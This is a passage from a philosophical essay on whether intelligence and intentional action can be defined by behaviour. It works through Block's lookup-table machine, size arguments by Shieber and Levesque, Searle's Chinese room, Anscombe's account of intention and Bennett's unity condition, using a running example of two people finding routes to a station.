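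I think this is correct, and it answers the complaint that the open-ended clause is meaningless. But examples alone don't determine how to continue a list. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to add two, gets as far as 1,000, and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, sincerely believing that he is going on in the same way. We continue Ann's list correctly because we can see that she is trying to get to the station and what she knows about the town. Our success shows that we have a concept of acting with understanding and can teach it, but not that the concept is only about behaviour. If someone asks what the new cases have in common with the old ones, we can only give the same answers as before. So appealing to examples also means accepting the circularity.

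A behaviourist could try putting a person who has learned from examples into the definition. Block understands the Turing test in this way. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person in other rooms, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. According to Block, the judge is there so that nobody has to specify the behaviour that counts as intelligent. But judges may mark down a machine that is intelligent in an unfamiliar style, and they are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and producing stock replies, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. If we instead ask the judges whether the machine is as intelligent as an average human being, the definition becomes circular, because it uses the word "intelligent".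 In any case, it would be odd if a machine's ability to think depended on how gullible its questioners were.

Block therefore drops the judge and defines conversational intelligence as a disposition to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. The word "sensibly" plays the same role here as "and so on" did in Ann's list, and Block strongly doubts that anyone can define it without begging the question. He still grants the behaviourist a definition, because he thinks he can describe a machine that would satisfy it but have no intelligence.

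## Could a system respond rightly in every case and understand nothing?

Suppose someone completes Ben's sheet. The town has forty streets, each of which may be open or shut, and every morning the council posts a notice of the closures. There are 2^40 possible notices, or about a trillion. The new sheet lists the best route to the station for each one, and has more lines for cancelled trains, lost strangers and anything else that might come up. Ben learns it all. He now turns wherever Ann would turn on any possible morning, so every if-then statement about Ann's behaviour is also true of Ben.

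Each line is still a separate learned routine. If a misprint spoils one line, Ben goes wrong only on mornings with that notice. Ann has something more like a map in her head, so if she is mistaken about where the footbridge leads, she will go wrong whenever the best route crosses the canal. When the town opens a forty-first street, Ann has to learn one new fact, but Ben has to learn another million million lines. Critics conclude that understanding can't consist in giving the right responses, however many, because each could be a separate routine.

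A defender might say that these are differences in disposition too. If someone told Ann that the footbridge had closed for good, she would change all her canal routes at once. But somebody can add lines to Ben's sheet for what to do after hearing the same news, or after anything else he might see or hear. The only conditionals that must still differ are about tampering with his memory, such as what he would do if we erased one line from it. Those describe the inner source of his behaviour, which a dispositional analysis deliberately leaves out.

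But Ben is a poor example of someone who understands nothing. He can read, he wants to catch the train, and he has sensibly decided to trust the sheet. Block makes a similar point about a man with a photographic memory who recites brilliant philosophical remarks that other people wrote for him. If the man wants to seem clever and works out that reciting will do it, he has at least some ability to think. So the argument needs something that gives all the right responses without having any wishes or beliefs.

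### Block's machine

Block describes such a system to defend what he calls psychologism, the thesis that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. If he is right, two systems could behave identically in all possible circumstances even though one was fully intelligent and the other had no intelligence at all.

Block begins by making the opposing view as strong as he can. He replaces the disposition to reply sensibly with a *capacity* to do so, which answers Chisholm and Geach as well as the other usual counterexamples to behaviourism. Hilary Putnam imagined "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but have no tendency to show it, and a paralysed person may be in pain and do nothing. Block thinks such cases don't undermine an account of intelligence as a capacity, because someone who is feigning stupidity or can't move still has that capacity,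 just as a pianist with her hands in her pockets can still play.

Block imagines every string of sentences that a typist could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because the keyboard has finitely many keys and a typist can press them only so many times in an hour. A large, clever and well-funded team goes through all the strings and keeps those in which every second sentence is a sensible contribution to the conversation so far. The replies need a definite personality, so Block suggests that of his Aunt Bertha, answering silly questions at a teletype. The team records the remaining strings on tape.

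A judge types sentence A. The machine searches the tape for strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C in that order, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. This continues for an hour. A more compact version stores a tree, with one reply for each remark the judge might make at each point, and the machine follows the branch that matches the conversation. Either version is a lookup table, a store that pairs each possible input with a response fixed in advance, and the machine processes the judge's remarks only by comparing strings of letters.

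The tape holds a sensible reply to whatever the judge types, so the machine has the capacity that was supposed to define intelligence. Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber points out in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the same objection to Turing's test in 1956.

The machine only types, whereas Ann and Ben can also walk. Block extends the argument to movement by imagining Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and pass on pictures made of black and white dots. Nobody would call the Martians stupid for having such eyes. But the number of possible pictures of a given grain is finite, and so is the number of sequences of them in an hour, so a team could in principle catalogue everything a Martian might see and store a movement to go with it. A robot built this way would match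 all of an intelligent creature's behaviour, but it would only be looking up stored responses, as the typing machine does with its tape.

### What is wrong with the machine?

Block argues that his condition about a system's internal workings doesn't change the meaning of "intelligent", even though we ordinarily judge people by what they say and do. He gives the example of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. Jones copies the first grandmaster's move onto the other board, then carries the second grandmaster's reply back to the first, and so on. The grandmasters are really playing each other, so Jones is certain to score one point out of two, and spectators who don't know the trick take him for a genius. The story suggests that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for performances that mislead us because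 they echo someone else's intelligence. Shieber describes a conversational version, a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's remarks to the other.

The Jones example is a good answer to the charge of changing the subject, but Jones isn't much like the machine. He never had the capacity to play, because he couldn't do it without the grandmasters. A defender of the dispositional analysis can catch him out, as Ryle caught out the drunk chess player, by asking what he would do against a single opponent. No such question will catch out the machine, because it replies without its programmers. The Jones example therefore shows that a performance can mislead us about intelligence, but not that a capacity can.

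Block also says that all the intelligence the machine exhibits belongs to its programmers. If it makes a good pun, one of them thought of that pun. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same tape might have arisen by cosmic accident. Block says in a footnote that the accidental machine would be just as unintelligent, since its information processing would be just as elementary. Drew McDermott, in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014), stipulates for this whole argument that the table must not come from sentient beings acting out the replies. The accidental tape meets this condition, and it is the better example because it involves no programmers whose intelligence could confuse us.

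Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. They object to identifying it with a mechanism because people's brains differ, and an animal or an artificial neural network may be as intelligent as a person at some task while working quite differently. Block agrees, and says we should go on calling the Martians intelligent even if their psychologists and ours found that they process information in quite another way. His thesis requires only that at least one kind of processing *fails* to produce intelligence. Barack and Jaegle's point shows that no particular mechanism is necessary, but a behaviourist needs the stronger claim that any mechanism that produces the right behaviour is sufficient.

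Someone could accept the stronger claim and say that the machine is intelligent. Michael Dummett, another Oxford philosopher, came close to this when he wrote that a robot which behaved like a speaker in all essential ways would have as good a claim to know a language as a human being, whatever its internal mechanisms. If he is right, the machine can get a joke by comparing rows of letters on its tape. This is hard to disprove, and our reactions to a machine that nobody will ever meet are not the best evidence. Block admits that he can't say exactly what "richness" the machine lacks, though he thinks it may have to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving. He adds that if a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one. That is a fair reply, though it would help to know what the machine lacks.

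### Tables and methods

Addition shows the difference between a table and a method very clearly. A table for adding any two ten-digit numbers needs an entry for every pair of numbers:

10^10 × 10^10 = 10^20 entries.

The method that children learn needs only an entry for each pair of digits, with and without a carry:

10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries.

Each of the 200 entries gives a digit to write down and a carry for the next column. For 7 and 8 with a carry of 1, for example, we write 6 and carry 1. To add two ten-digit numbers, we start on the right with no carry and look up ten entries. If the numbers have twenty digits, the big table grows to 10^40 entries, while the small one still has 200 and we look up twenty of them instead of ten. As *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) observes, enough memory can reduce the work of computing to a minimum, and people do this on a small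 scale whenever they recall an answer they know by heart. In column addition, we recall the sums of single digits and use carrying to extend them to longer numbers.

Each entry in the small table is used in an enormous number of sums, so the entries are not isolated in the way Ben's lines are. If we erased the entry for 7 and 8 with no carry, about one sum in twenty would go wrong, whereas erasing an entry from the big table would spoil exactly one of the 10^20 sums. At least part of the missing richness is that, when a person uses the method, what he does about one sum bears on what he does about others.

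Conversation is much worse than addition for anyone who relies on a table. Suppose that at each turn the judge can choose among a million remarks, which is not many, and that there are twenty turns. Then the last turn alone needs

(10^6)^20 = 10^120 entries.

Block's own figures for an hour's conversation are larger. He cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words, assumes arbitrarily that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences an hour, which gives 10^1500 strings. The tree version has to branch only at the judge's fifty sentences, so it needs about 10^750 entries, which is still far more than the number of particles in the universe.

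### Could such a table exist?

Many computer scientists think these numbers weaken the argument. They reason that no such table can exist, so anything that actually succeeds over a large range of cases must be doing something cleverer than looking up answers. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* reports Jack Copeland's view that Turing's remarks in a 1952 broadcast suggest a reply of this kind.

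In 2009 Hector Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, developed the reply with an example from arithmetic. A person who can't add sits in a room, and people pass in sheets of paper, each with twenty ten-digit numbers on it. He has a book with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. He turns to the chapter for the first number, the section for the second, and so on until he finds the sum, which he copies out without having done any adding. But the book has 10^200 entries, and on Levesque's figures each atom in the universe would have to hold 10^100 of them. A second book, no bigger than a pamphlet, does the same job with a ten-by-ten table of digits and four short procedures for working through the columns. Levesque says that anyone who memorised this one would have learned to add.

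He then argues that there is no third possibility. Once the table is too big to store, the only way to get the sums right without outside help is to take the numbers apart, deal with the pieces and put the results together. Levesque would call any such procedure addition, however strange it was. Holding a conversation in Chinese is far more complicated than adding, so he thinks it ludicrous to suppose that someone could fake it with a trick.

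This argument is convincing for addition because we know what a workable method of adding has to do. We don't know that about conversation, and Levesque says that for now we can only describe such a method vaguely. The argument also requires a range of cases too large to store in a table. A table for adding two ten-digit numbers would need 10^20 entries, which was about the limit of what engineers could build when he wrote. Such a table could therefore have existed, and Levesque agrees that someone who used it in a single step wouldn't be adding.

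Shieber worked out how long a conversation would have to be, starting with a statistical argument. Suppose a system replies sensibly in at least three quarters of k conversations picked at random from all possible ones. If it could manage fewer than half of all possible conversations, its chance of doing this well would be less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and 1 in 10^27 for a thousand. So the system almost certainly has a general capacity and was not just lucky with the questions.

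The second part concerns storage. Physicists have derived an upper limit of around 10^120 bits on the information in the accessible universe, which Shieber raises to 10^200 to be safe. (The 10^120 entries for twenty turns would reach the original limit even at one bit each, enough for "yes" or "no".) English carries about one bit per letter, so there are roughly 10^200 different passages of ordinary English about 670 letters long. Such a passage has about 140 words and takes less than a minute to say, so a machine that relied on memorised replies would run out of storage within the first minute. Even if the estimate of 10^200 bits were too low by a factor of 10^1000, the machine would run out within about 800 words. Shieber's later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), also allows for the time that signals take to travel, and in a post called *in support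 of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) he says such a machine could last only a few seconds.

The weak point is the phrase "at random", because human judges don't choose evenly among all possible conversations. They say hello and ask about the weather, so a table that covered only likely openings might last longer than one that had to be ready for anything. Block suggests a hybrid machine with a modest number of stored trees and a bag of tricks like Weizenbaum's. It would only have to do as well as ordinary people, who get bored, misread the question and talk about themselves. McDermott excludes such hybrids by another of his ground rules, which requires the table to be exhaustive and not rest on some vaguely imagined set of tricks. He is right to do so if the question is whether a *table* could pass. But people who build machines don't have to follow that rule, so a judge who wants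 evidence of understanding should ask questions that no designer is likely to have expected.

A compact procedure isn't necessarily intelligent either. Shieber claims only to have answered the argument from the table. Block had already described a computer that simulates a philosopher by calculating the paths of all the particles in her body. It solves the same equations over and over, so it needs no more storage for a year's conversation than for an hour's, and Block suggests that it still isn't doing philosophy. This example is much less persuasive than the tape, because the computer has to keep track of everything that happens in the philosopher's brain and so doesn't lack complexity. Block made a similar suggestion about a robot that works from a description of a person's psychology, but according to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that this suggestion went too far.

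### Why the sizes don't rescue the definition

Block replies to these calculations that his machine only has to be logically possible. The behaviourist is defining intelligence, and a definition must be right about imaginary cases as well as actual ones. Nobody could define measles as a rash, even if no other disease caused one. Block also suggested that the machine might be physically possible if matter were infinitely divisible and its tapes could fit inside something the size of a head. Shieber answers that the limit on information holds however finely matter divides. He seems to be right about this, but he grants that the machine is conceivable, which is enough to refute the definition.

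The calculations make behaviour very good evidence. If a stranger in the town can find his way round any closure we invent, we needn't worry that he has a sheet with a million million lines in his head. But we infer from his success, and from facts about how much a brain can store, that he has some compact way of working out routes, which is a conclusion about what goes on inside him. Anyone who answers Block in this way has agreed with him that the difference between Ann and the completed Ben is internal.

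Dennett proposed amending the definition so that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, that is, without a method whose demands multiply with every extra step. The table uses such a method, since each new turn makes it a million times larger. Block replies that the amended definition is already psychologism, because it sets a condition on how the system produces its responses. The condition is also hard to state correctly. If the system only has to postpone the explosion until after the test, a table may qualify when the test is short enough. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, human beings may not qualify, since our own methods might also become unmanageable on long enough problems.

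In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computation theorist Scott Aaronson notes that this line of thought implies that, of two programs with exactly the same inputs and outputs, one could have a mind and the other not, *because* the first is small. He finds this extremely interesting but declines to say whether it is true. He uses the table instead to show that anyone who claims a computer could never pass Turing's test must say something about time and memory, because a table for conversations of limited length is finite and a computer could in principle use it.

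A behaviourist might instead say that Ann's capacity has no limit, whereas any table is finite. But Ann will die, and no human could pass a test lasting five hundred years. We can say that she *would* carry on if she had unlimited memory, never got bored and never needed to sleep. As Block points out, this means distinguishing her way of working things out from her memory and her motives, and a behaviourist isn't entitled to distinguish parts of the mind.

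### The Chinese room

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle published a thought experiment that is often mentioned together with Block's. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a large book of rules. People pass him messages in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the ones the rules give in reply and passes them back. The people outside find his replies as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what any of the messages mean. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's target was "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. The man does what a computer does when it runs a program, and he doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

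Unlike Block's argument, Searle's doesn't depend on the machine being extremely simple inside. The rules in the book could be compact and ingenious, with methods for learning, reasoning and remembering, and the man would still say that he didn't know a word of Chinese. So the size calculations alone can't answer Searle. Aaronson reports the reply that the story misleads us by making us picture something like a giant table, and that a compact program would need concepts and powers of reasoning, much as a mind does. This may make it seem less absurd that the program understands, but Searle objected to programs of every kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he held that a program deals with symbols purely by their form, that minds have meanings, and that manipulating symbols by their form can never produce meaning. Shieber calls this an article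 of faith.

The best-known answer is the systems reply. The man is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system of man and book understands Chinese. Searle responded by having the man memorise the book and throw it away. The man is then the whole system, and he still doesn't understand Chinese.

Levesque objects that this depends on the book. If it were a long manual for translating between Chinese and English, the man could read a question, think of an answer and write it in Chinese, and he would have learned the language by the time he had memorised the manual. Levesque suspects that *any* book that worked would teach Chinese to the person who memorised it, just as the pamphlet teaches addition. But the pamphlet is an awkward example for him, because he allows that the person who learns it may never have heard of addition, and that we could replace the digits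 with unfamiliar signs. This person would always turn rows of squiggles into the correct squiggles without knowing that he is adding or that the squiggles stand for numbers. Levesque says he knows how to add, and that seems right. It also seems right that he is not aware of what he is doing, and Searle would say the same of the man who memorised the book. Proving that the procedure is compact doesn't show that either of them has this awareness.

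It is less clear that Searle can draw his conclusion from what the man is aware of. None of Ann's brain cells knows the way to the station, but Ann does, so a part can lack the understanding that the whole has. When the man memorises the book, the whole system is inside his head, but it doesn't follow that he is aware of everything the system does. Searle needs the further premise that if the man isn't aware of understanding Chinese, nothing there understands it. People who already believe that understanding requires awareness will accept this premise, but the argument gives those who doubt it no reason to change their minds.

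### Connection without awareness

Block's argument needs no premise about awareness. The completed Ben differs from Ann, as far as her routes are concerned, because none of his lines depends on any other, and a system could lack this fault without being aware of anything. A route-finding program in a car has a map of the forty streets and a procedure that works outwards from the starting point, recording the shortest way to each junction it reaches. If we delete the footbridge from the map, every route that used it changes. If the town opens a forty-first street, the program needs one more entry. The program is like Ann in these respects, but few people think it is aware of what it is doing.

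Some will say that the program has a modest understanding of the town's layout. If they are right, this sort of understanding doesn't require awareness. Probably more people will say that it understands nothing. They can't point to isolated routines, because the program has none, so they need another reason for saying that Ann understands and the program doesn't. One difference is that somebody has to type in the program's destination. If every train is cancelled, it will still give the quickest way to the platform, while Ann will look for a bus.

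## Must the agent see different situations as bearing on one aim?

Walking on to the station and turning back to find a bus are opposite movements, but Ann would do either for the same reason, which is that she wants to get to her sister's. Critics of the dispositional analysis can turn this into a positive argument. Until now they have mostly argued that a list of if-then statements leaves something out, whereas this argument is about what the missing thing is:

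1. A person who acts with understanding responds in unlike ways to unlike situations, yet these responses belong together.
2. They belong together because each of them serves the same end.
3. The fact that they serve the same end explains what she does only if she takes each situation as bearing on that end.
4. An analysis of acting with understanding has to mention whatever makes this explanation work.
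5. So the analysis has to mention how she sees her situations, as well as what the situations are and what she does in them.

The argument depends mainly on step 3. Anyone who has tried to finish Ann's list has more or less accepted the first two steps, because we could only work out how to continue it from her aim. Block's tape gives all the right responses without being intelligent, which counts against rejecting step 4 on the ground that an analysis only has to pick out the right cases.

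An example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations* makes step 3 plausible. Joe hates about forty cities. They happen to be all the cities he knows whose governments have a ward system, but he hates each one for a different reason. We can sum up his hatreds in a single sentence about wards, but that sentence doesn't explain any of them or give us reason to expect him to hate the next such city he visits. If Ann's detours were like this, it would be an accident that they all lead to the station. The obvious way to rule out an accident is to say that she turns left at the traffic cones *because* she sees that this will get her there. The argument depends on whether there is any other way to rule it out.

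The answer also depends on what "takes" and "sees" mean. They could mean only that the situation affects Ann as one in which turning left leads to the station, whether or not she is conscious of this or could put it into words. Or they could mean that Ann knows what she is doing and why, and could tell us if we asked. Both are ways of being aware of what one is doing, but the second requires much more.

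### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) gives the fullest account of the more demanding kind of awareness. Anscombe identifies intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, where the question asks for the agent's reason and not just for a cause. If someone knocks a cup off a table because a face at the window made him jump, he can tell us what caused it, but he had no reason for doing it. The question also doesn't apply if the agent replies that he wasn't aware he was doing it. "For no particular reason" is a good answer, but Anscombe argues that if nobody could ever give any other, there would be no such question and no intentional action.

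Whether a person is aware of doing something depends on how we describe the action. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* reproduces an example in which a man knows that he is sawing a plank, but not that it is oak, that it belongs to Smith, or that his saw is squeaking. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action under two descriptions, and he does it intentionally only under the first.

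Anscombe's main example is a man working a hand pump to fill the cistern that supplies a house with drinking water. Somebody has poisoned the well. Endlessly many descriptions are true of the man while he pumps, such as that he is contracting certain muscles, wearing out the soles of his shoes and casting a moving shadow on a rockery. If we ask why he is moving his arm up and down, he says he is pumping. If we ask why he is pumping, he says he is topping up the water supply. If he knows about the poison and wants it to reach the people in the house, he can add that he is poisoning them. Each answer describes the same action more broadly, and each thing he mentions is a means to the next. Casting the shadow is not part of this series, and if he doesn't know about the poison, the series ends with topping up the water supply.

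We can often keep asking why an agent is doing something. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains that later answers may go beyond any description of what is happening now, and then they give only the further intention with which the agent acts. A man poisoning a household might hope that better people will govern once its members are dead, but nobody watching him could say that he is now installing a better government.

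Anscombe doesn't suppose that the man runs through these answers in his head. She thinks that Aristotle described the same order when he wrote about practical reasoning, and that it would be absurd to read him as reporting what people think whenever they act. In *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, Speaks (2004) lists among her earlier conclusions that no "extra features" accompany intentional actions. So she isn't proposing the inner act of consideration that Ryle attacked, although showing that her view escapes his regress requires a separate argument.

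Anscombe says that the man knows what he is intentionally doing without observing it, and she calls this *practical knowledge*. An onlooker finds out that the man is pumping by watching him, but the man doesn't have to look at his own arm. She compares a shopper who carries a list with a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective writes "margarine" and the shopper has bought butter, the detective should correct his notes. If the shopper's list has butter on it and he comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he did, not in the list. According to Anscombe, modern philosophers have overlooked practical knowledge because they assume that all knowledge is like the detective's, which has to match facts that are already there.

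If we ask Ann and Ben Anscombe's question "Why?" as they turn left at the cones, they will give different answers. Ann is turning left to reach the footbridge, so that she can cross the canal to the side the station is on. Ben is turning left because his sheet pairs a blocked Mill Lane with a left turn, and he is following the sheet to get to the station. So he too is acting intentionally and knows what he is doing. But he has no intermediate aims like Ann's of reaching the footbridge and crossing the canal, and he can't say how this particular turn helps, except that it is the one on the sheet. Both of them cross the canal, but only Ann does so in order to get to the station's side.

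This seems to be the right account of the difference between Ann and Ben, and it is more precise than saying that she is aware and he is not. Anscombe makes the account easier to apply by adding that someone who does P in order that Q must treat the admission "but if P, Q won't happen" as incompatible with having that intention. If Ann admits that the footbridge now ends at a locked fence, she can't go on claiming to cross it in order to catch the train. A defender of the dispositional analysis could add another conditional to the list, that if Ann came to admit this, she would stop. But the if-clause is then about what she admits to be true, which a strict analysis can't mention.

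### The man with the carbon paper

Kneer, in *Success and Knowledge in action*, reports that philosophers have almost universally rejected Anscombe's claim that anyone who acts intentionally knows what he is doing, because of one counterexample from the American philosopher Donald Davidson. A man is writing on a pad with carbon paper between the sheets, and he presses hard because he wants ten legible copies. He doesn't know whether the tenth is coming out, and isn't even confident that it is. If it does come out, he has surely made ten copies intentionally, but he didn't know that he was making ten. In Davidson's view, he knew only that he was trying to.

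Michael Thompson and Will Small reply by pointing to the form of the verb. "She is crossing the road" can be true of a woman who never reaches the other side because a bus hits her halfway. Likewise, "he is making ten copies" describes something under way, and the man can know that he is making them without knowing how it will end.

This is convincing if he can check his work. If he plans to look at the bottom sheet when he has finished, and to write the page again if it is too faint, then he is engaged in making ten copies even while he is getting only seven, and he knows this as well as anyone could. It is less convincing if he has one sheet, one attempt and no chance to check. A defender of Anscombe can say that he is then more like a gambler who hopes to throw a six, and who doesn't throw it intentionally when it comes up. But pressing hard helps to produce copies, while hoping has no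 effect on how a die lands. An archer who hits a distant target one time in three still seems to hit it intentionally, so Davidson's example probably does refute the claim that we always know we are doing what we intentionally do.

Kneer, who wants to rescue Anscombe's account, thinks it faces an even stronger objection. While a person is acting, there is no fact yet about whether he will succeed, so his belief that he is bringing about his goal isn't yet true, and he can't know it. The reply about the form of the verb works better here, because it is already true that Ann is walking to the station, even if she will turn her ankle in the churchyard.

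Another way to defend practical knowledge is to claim less for it. On Richard Moran's reading, which Ozaltun discusses in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, the agent knows without observation only the description under which her action is intentional. She has practical knowledge of what happens in the sense that, if she succeeds, this description will be true of what she has done. Ozaltun objects that it isn't clear how such knowledge could bear on what happens. This objection is serious if we want to explain Ann's behaviour, because her knowledge of where the footbridge leads affects where she goes.

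The argument from the common aim can survive Davidson's example because step 3 doesn't require anyone to know that he is succeeding. The man with the carbon paper presses hard because he thinks he must in order to make ten copies. If he had no view about this, we couldn't explain why he was leaning on his pen. He may not know that he is succeeding, but he still sees what he is doing as a means to his end. Davidson himself thought that action requires the agent to know what he is doing under *some* description, though it may be as uninformative as "moving my body in just the way this needs".

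Philosophers disagree about how the agent's view explains the action. Davidson held that people's beliefs and desires cause their intentional actions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a deep opposition between theories that explain intentional action by a mental state of intending and theories that don't. Ryle would have sided against Davidson. In *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, Small (2017) argues that Ryle was attacking the general view that behaviour is unintelligent in itself and gets its intelligence from a mental cause, which Small calls "causalism". On Small's reading, Ryle would reject this view even if the cause were a special, wordless kind of know-how. But step 3 doesn't say that Ann's seeing the footbridge as a way to the station is an event that happens before she turns. Ryle could accept the step, since he too describes skilled people as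 thinking what they are doing.

### Goals without awareness

Perhaps Ann's behaviour depends on her goal in some way that doesn't involve her seeing anything. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor proposed in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964) that we explain an action by purpose when we say that it happened because the goal required it. Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, puts the idea in a form that makes it easy to examine. For an animal x, an action A and a goal G:

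x is A/G = x's situation and build are such that, if x soon does A, x will shortly afterwards reach G.

Explanation by purpose then rests on a law:

For every A, whenever x is A/G, x does A if it can.

If an animal's aim is to eat, it will kill when killing leads to eating and climb when climbing does. This law unites very different responses by their common aim, and it describes the animal's situation without mentioning what the animal believes or is aware of. If a similar law is true of Ann, the fact that her detours serve one aim can explain them without step 3.

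A behaviourist might welcome this. B. F. Skinner claimed that purpose is essentially a matter of operant behaviour, which is behaviour that has become more frequent because of its consequences, such as a rat pressing a lever that has brought it food. Ringen argues in *Explanation, Teleology, and Operant Behaviorism* that Taylor's analysis gives this claim fairly limited support and undermines Taylor's own charge that all behaviourists are committed to mechanical explanation.

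Taylor saw behaviourists as his opponents, but in *The Problem of Verification*, a chapter of the same book, he also considers a "centralist" theory, whose basic laws would link surroundings to behaviour through states of the organism. It would resemble explanation by purpose without using any genuinely psychological concepts. He thought evidence could settle this sort of dispute conclusively in only one direction, presumably because finding mechanical laws that covered everything would settle it, but failing to find them never could.

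Taken literally, the law is false of every animal. Bennett offers to prove this for any creature and any goal. For example, he could arrange for the creature to get food if, and only if, it lies down and stands up three times in quick succession. Doing this would then lead to eating, but the creature won't do it unless something informs it of the arrangement. So he amends the law to say that whenever x *registers* that it is A/G, it does A. "Registers" is his own term, and he makes it deliberately undemanding. Belief is one kind of registration, but simpler animals may register things without having anything that deserves to be called a belief.

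Bennett also asks what entitles us to explain anything by a goal, since each movement an animal makes presumably has a chemical explanation too, and chemistry is wider and more exact. His answer, which goes back to his book *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976), is that the goal may unite episodes that chemistry leaves scattered. It lets us predict that a fox will go after that rabbit *somehow*, when we couldn't predict which muscles it will use. He calls the resulting requirement the *unity condition*. We can state it for the pairs that make up a dispositional analysis:

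(S1, R1), (S2, R2), ..., (Sn, Rn)

where each S is a situation and each R is the agent's response to it. These pairs entitle us to explain the agent's behaviour by a goal G only if:

- in every Si, the agent has evidence that Ri will lead to G, and does Ri; and
- no single mechanical generalisation covers the same pairs.

A mechanical generalisation links one *sensory* kind of input with one *motor* kind of output, as in "Whenever it smells this chemical, it tenses these muscles". The generalisation "Whenever it has evidence of a leopard, it does something that tends to get it away" is not mechanical, because the evidence may be a smell, a cough in the grass or a silence among the birds, and getting away may mean running, climbing or keeping still. Bennett thinks that if the animal turns out to be responding to one smell with one movement in all these cases, we should stop talking about leopards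 and describe the smell. Whether we should do so depends on whether such a mechanism exists, not on whether anybody has found it.

Bennett later added a further requirement, to deal with cases like Joe's:

- it is no coincidence that the agent has a whole collection of pairings that lead to G.

A common cause isn't enough. Suppose one enormous mutation gave an animal a hundred ways of getting food that its parents lacked. They would share a cause, but after seeing ten of them, we would have no reason to expect the rest. There has to be an explanation of why the animal has many mechanisms *that get it food*. Evolution can provide one, because the animal's ancestors kept the mechanisms that fed them. So can a designer who chose the mechanisms for that purpose, or the animal's own ability to learn what works.

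### Thermostats, missiles and Ben's sheet

A thermostat that keeps a room near 68 degrees fails the unity condition. We could say that it wants the room at 68 and thinks that closing the switch will warm the room, but we can describe everything it does without mentioning 68 as a goal. Its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 and opens when it rises to 70.

A homing missile is a harder case, because it follows a different path each time and can correct for a target that dodges. Bennett's chameleon gives a useful parallel. We naturally think that a chameleon flicks out its tongue because it wants the fly. We might change our minds if we found one simple mechanism that ties the direction of the tongue to the position of the fly. Suppose, similarly, that the missile measures the angle between its heading and a source of heat, and steers by the formula

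rate of turn = k × angle

where k is a constant. There is no limit to the number of angles, so the missile has endlessly many pairs of situations and responses, but one line of mathematics covers them all. The length of a list is therefore no sign of a goal. We can still say that the missile has an aim, as people do, but on Bennett's account this tells us nothing about its behaviour that the formula leaves out.

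Christopher Peacocke objected that Bennett would have to deny a goal to any creature with only one way of catching flies. Bennett accepts this if the creature always makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus. But if it makes the same movement in response to many different sights, sounds and smells, he counts it as having a goal, because those inputs have nothing in common except what they are evidence of.

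Ann passes easily, since her situations differ physically from one another, and so do her responses. It is no coincidence that her responses all help her get where she is going, since she has spent years finding out what helps.

But Ben passes too. Once he has learned the completed sheet, his pairs are the same as Ann's, and no simple formula covers them. They aren't a coincidence either, because somebody wrote the sheet to get people to the station, and Bennett accepts a designer in place of evolution. With his memorised lines, Ben resembles the imaginary animals Bennett calls "frozen", which have a huge stock of inborn, finely adjusted responses but could never drop one that had begun to fail or keep a new one that happened to work. They would soon die if their surroundings changed, but Bennett allows that their goals would explain what they do. So his conditions correctly count someone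 who follows the sheet as heading for the station, but they don't explain what Ann has that Ben lacks.

The unity condition seems at first to favour Ben. Bennett most readily accepts explanation by a goal when the pattern involves thousands of separate mechanisms. Ben has about a trillion, whereas Ann's mental map sounds more like the single mechanism that disqualified the thermostat. Bennett can answer that "takes the shortest open route to the station" doesn't describe a sensory kind or a motor kind, so it isn't a mechanical generalisation in his sense. Ann's behaviour can then still be explained by a goal, and so, probably, can the route-finding program's.

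The contrast between Ann and Ben goes back to Descartes, who wrote in 1637 that machines would act only from "the disposition of their organs", because they would need a separate arrangement for each action, while reason is a universal instrument that serves in all kinds of situations. Bennett replies that a universal instrument must itself be a collection of particular ones, but adds that two mechanisms can share most of their matter. He suggests, without developing the idea, that we may count a system as thinking and wanting only if responses that serve the same goal tend to have physically overlapping routes inside it.

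The separate lines of Ben's sheet lack this overlap. If this suggestion is right, it distinguishes Ann from Ben without mentioning awareness. But it is a condition on the agent's inner workings, so it doesn't rescue the dispositional analysis. It is also a better criterion than the requirement about coincidence, which excludes Block's tape if it came about by cosmic accident but not if a team wrote it, even though the two tapes would work in exactly the same way.

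### Acting on a mistake

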